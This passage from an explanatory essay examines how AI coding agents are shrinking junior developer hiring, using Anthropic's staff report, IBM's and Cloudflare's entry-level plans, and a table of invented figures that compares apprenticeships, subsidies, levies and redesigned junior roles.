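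The evidence doesn't settle whether beginners can become experienced developers by directing agents. Agents came into wide use in 2025, so the first people to begin their careers with them have less than two years' experience. In the Claude Code sessions, intermediate expertise was enough to get most of the benefit, which lowers the level a beginner has to reach. But the Korean students complained that they saw only good examples. Directing agents will teach beginners judgement only if they find out when the agent was wrong, and at first someone else usually has to tell them.

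Another reply is that the shortage of senior developers would end on its own, because their pay would rise and firms that couldn't afford them would go back to training juniors. The UK charity CodeYourFuture found that 64 percent of firms expect a wave of "AI regret" in which they will have to rehire engineers, according to The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026). CodeYourFuture trains people for these jobs and so has an interest in the result.

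In the invented industry, this cure would take decades. Suppose employers notice the problem after ten years, when there are 225 seniors, and go back to hiring ten juniors a year. The number of seniors keeps falling for another five years, to 200, because the new juniors are still in training. It stays at 200 until year 30, while ten people a year become senior and ten retire, and returns to 250 in year 40. Employers could speed this up by hiring more than ten juniors a year, but each junior needs a senior's time, and there would be too few seniors. Guido Friebel and colleagues, whose work Ide cites, also find that an AI shock can cause hiring freezes followed by swings in hiring.

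Higher pay for seniors gives firms a mixed incentive to train juniors, because a trained developer becomes more valuable to them but also more attractive to rivals. So firms will probably start training juniors again eventually if they still need seniors, but someone who graduates in the meantime may be 40 by then.

### What employers have done

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a firm turning away from juniors. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said in an interview that the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's headline about the interview, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, goes further than he did.

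Anthropic's report on its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that junior jobs had become a smaller share of technical hiring as agents spread through the company. According to figures from the full report, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. Job advertisements for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, just after the release of the models that Orosz regards as the tipping point.

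Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, reports that juniors' share of Anthropic's technical staff "dropped from about 21% to 14%". The company also tripled in size in a year, while technical staff went from 61 to 56 percent of employees. If all these figures cover about the same period, Anthropic has roughly 1.8 times as many junior technical staff as it had at the start, though most of the growth has been in other staff.

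The report attributes the change to AI, and its evidence is fairly good for evidence from a single firm. About a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. Managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge. But outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the report's framing and the motives behind it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report that its product replaces junior staff also advertises that product.

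The case also bears on Ide's question of whether AI lets experts take on more novices. Engineers at Anthropic were saving code changes at five times the rate of six months earlier, and by August their agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But people's attention had become the bottleneck, and engineers used the extra capacity to supervise agents instead of juniors. Wilmers and colleagues list what the company is doing for its staff, including share ownership and moves to new roles, but concede that none of it directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

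Other firms have announced plans to hire more beginners. In February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including hiring of software developers. IBM had rewritten the jobs so that junior developers spend less time on routine code and more with customers. LaMoreaux argued that a company that stops hiring beginners will later have to hire mid-level people from competitors at a higher cost. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, set a goal of hiring 1,111 interns in 2026.

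These are plans, and an internship is not a permanent job. The Global Recruiter reports that 48 percent of the UK firms in the CodeYourFuture survey expect to employ more developers in two years' time and only 4 percent plan cuts, but those figures don't separate juniors from seniors. The firms most often wanted early-career candidates to be adaptable (49 percent) and willing to learn (40 percent), ahead of knowing a particular programming language, which suggests that they intend to train the people they hire.

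### Apprenticeships, subsidies and new junior roles

Remedies work by changing the employer's calculation, and they can be compared using the earlier example. In every row after the first, AI does the routine work the junior used to do. The figures are invented.

| Change | Net cost of training | Years to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | 2.5 |
| AI, and nothing else changes | $200,000 | 5 |
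| Apprentice pay of $50,000 a year | $140,000 | 3.5 |
| Wage subsidy of $30,000 a year | $140,000 | 3.5 |
| New duties worth $50,000 a year | $120,000 | 3 |
| Training takes one year instead of two | $100,000 | 2.5 |

Low apprentice pay and a hiring subsidy save a firm money in the same way, but apprentices pay for one and taxpayers for the other. Low pay also keeps out people whose families can't support them. Subsidies are expensive because firms collect them for people they would have hired anyway. If a firm would have hired eight juniors and a subsidy of $30,000 a year for each junior persuades it to hire ten, the government spends $300,000 a year to create two jobs, or $150,000 per job. Paying only for juniors above last year's number would reduce that waste, but it would reward firms that had already stopped hiring.

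Neither measure deals with poaching, but a levy does, by making firms that don't train help pay for those that do. Britain charges large employers 0.5 percent of their pay bill and lets them spend the money on apprenticeships. Contracts can also discourage trained developers from leaving by making them repay the cost of their training, but this can trap people in bad jobs, and California has banned most such contracts since January 2026.

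In Ide's model, how well novices develop depends on whom they learn from, so a subsidy for junior jobs at any firm could fill positions without producing many good seniors. The subsidy would be more effective at firms with the best engineers, but those firms have the least obvious need for it.

Redesigned jobs cost the public nothing and, going by the table, could close most of the gap if the new duties are worth $50,000. That depends on the junior finding useful work that AI can't do, such as talking to customers. One senior whom Yu and Moon interviewed described a version built around learning. A newcomer first corrects something as small as a missing full stop in a live product and takes the change through review and release. The tasks then grow, without instructions on how to solve them, until the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and fix it. An AI agent could do the first task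 in seconds, so the team is paying the newcomer to learn.

Yu and Moon would like universities to do something similar by requiring some courses whose aims students can't meet by using AI. They compare this with aviation, where the American regulator urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand to keep the skill, and with nuclear power, where licensed operators have to practise emergencies in simulators. Both measures preserve skills that people already have, whereas junior developers still need to acquire theirs. Most software firms also have no regulator that could require such practice.
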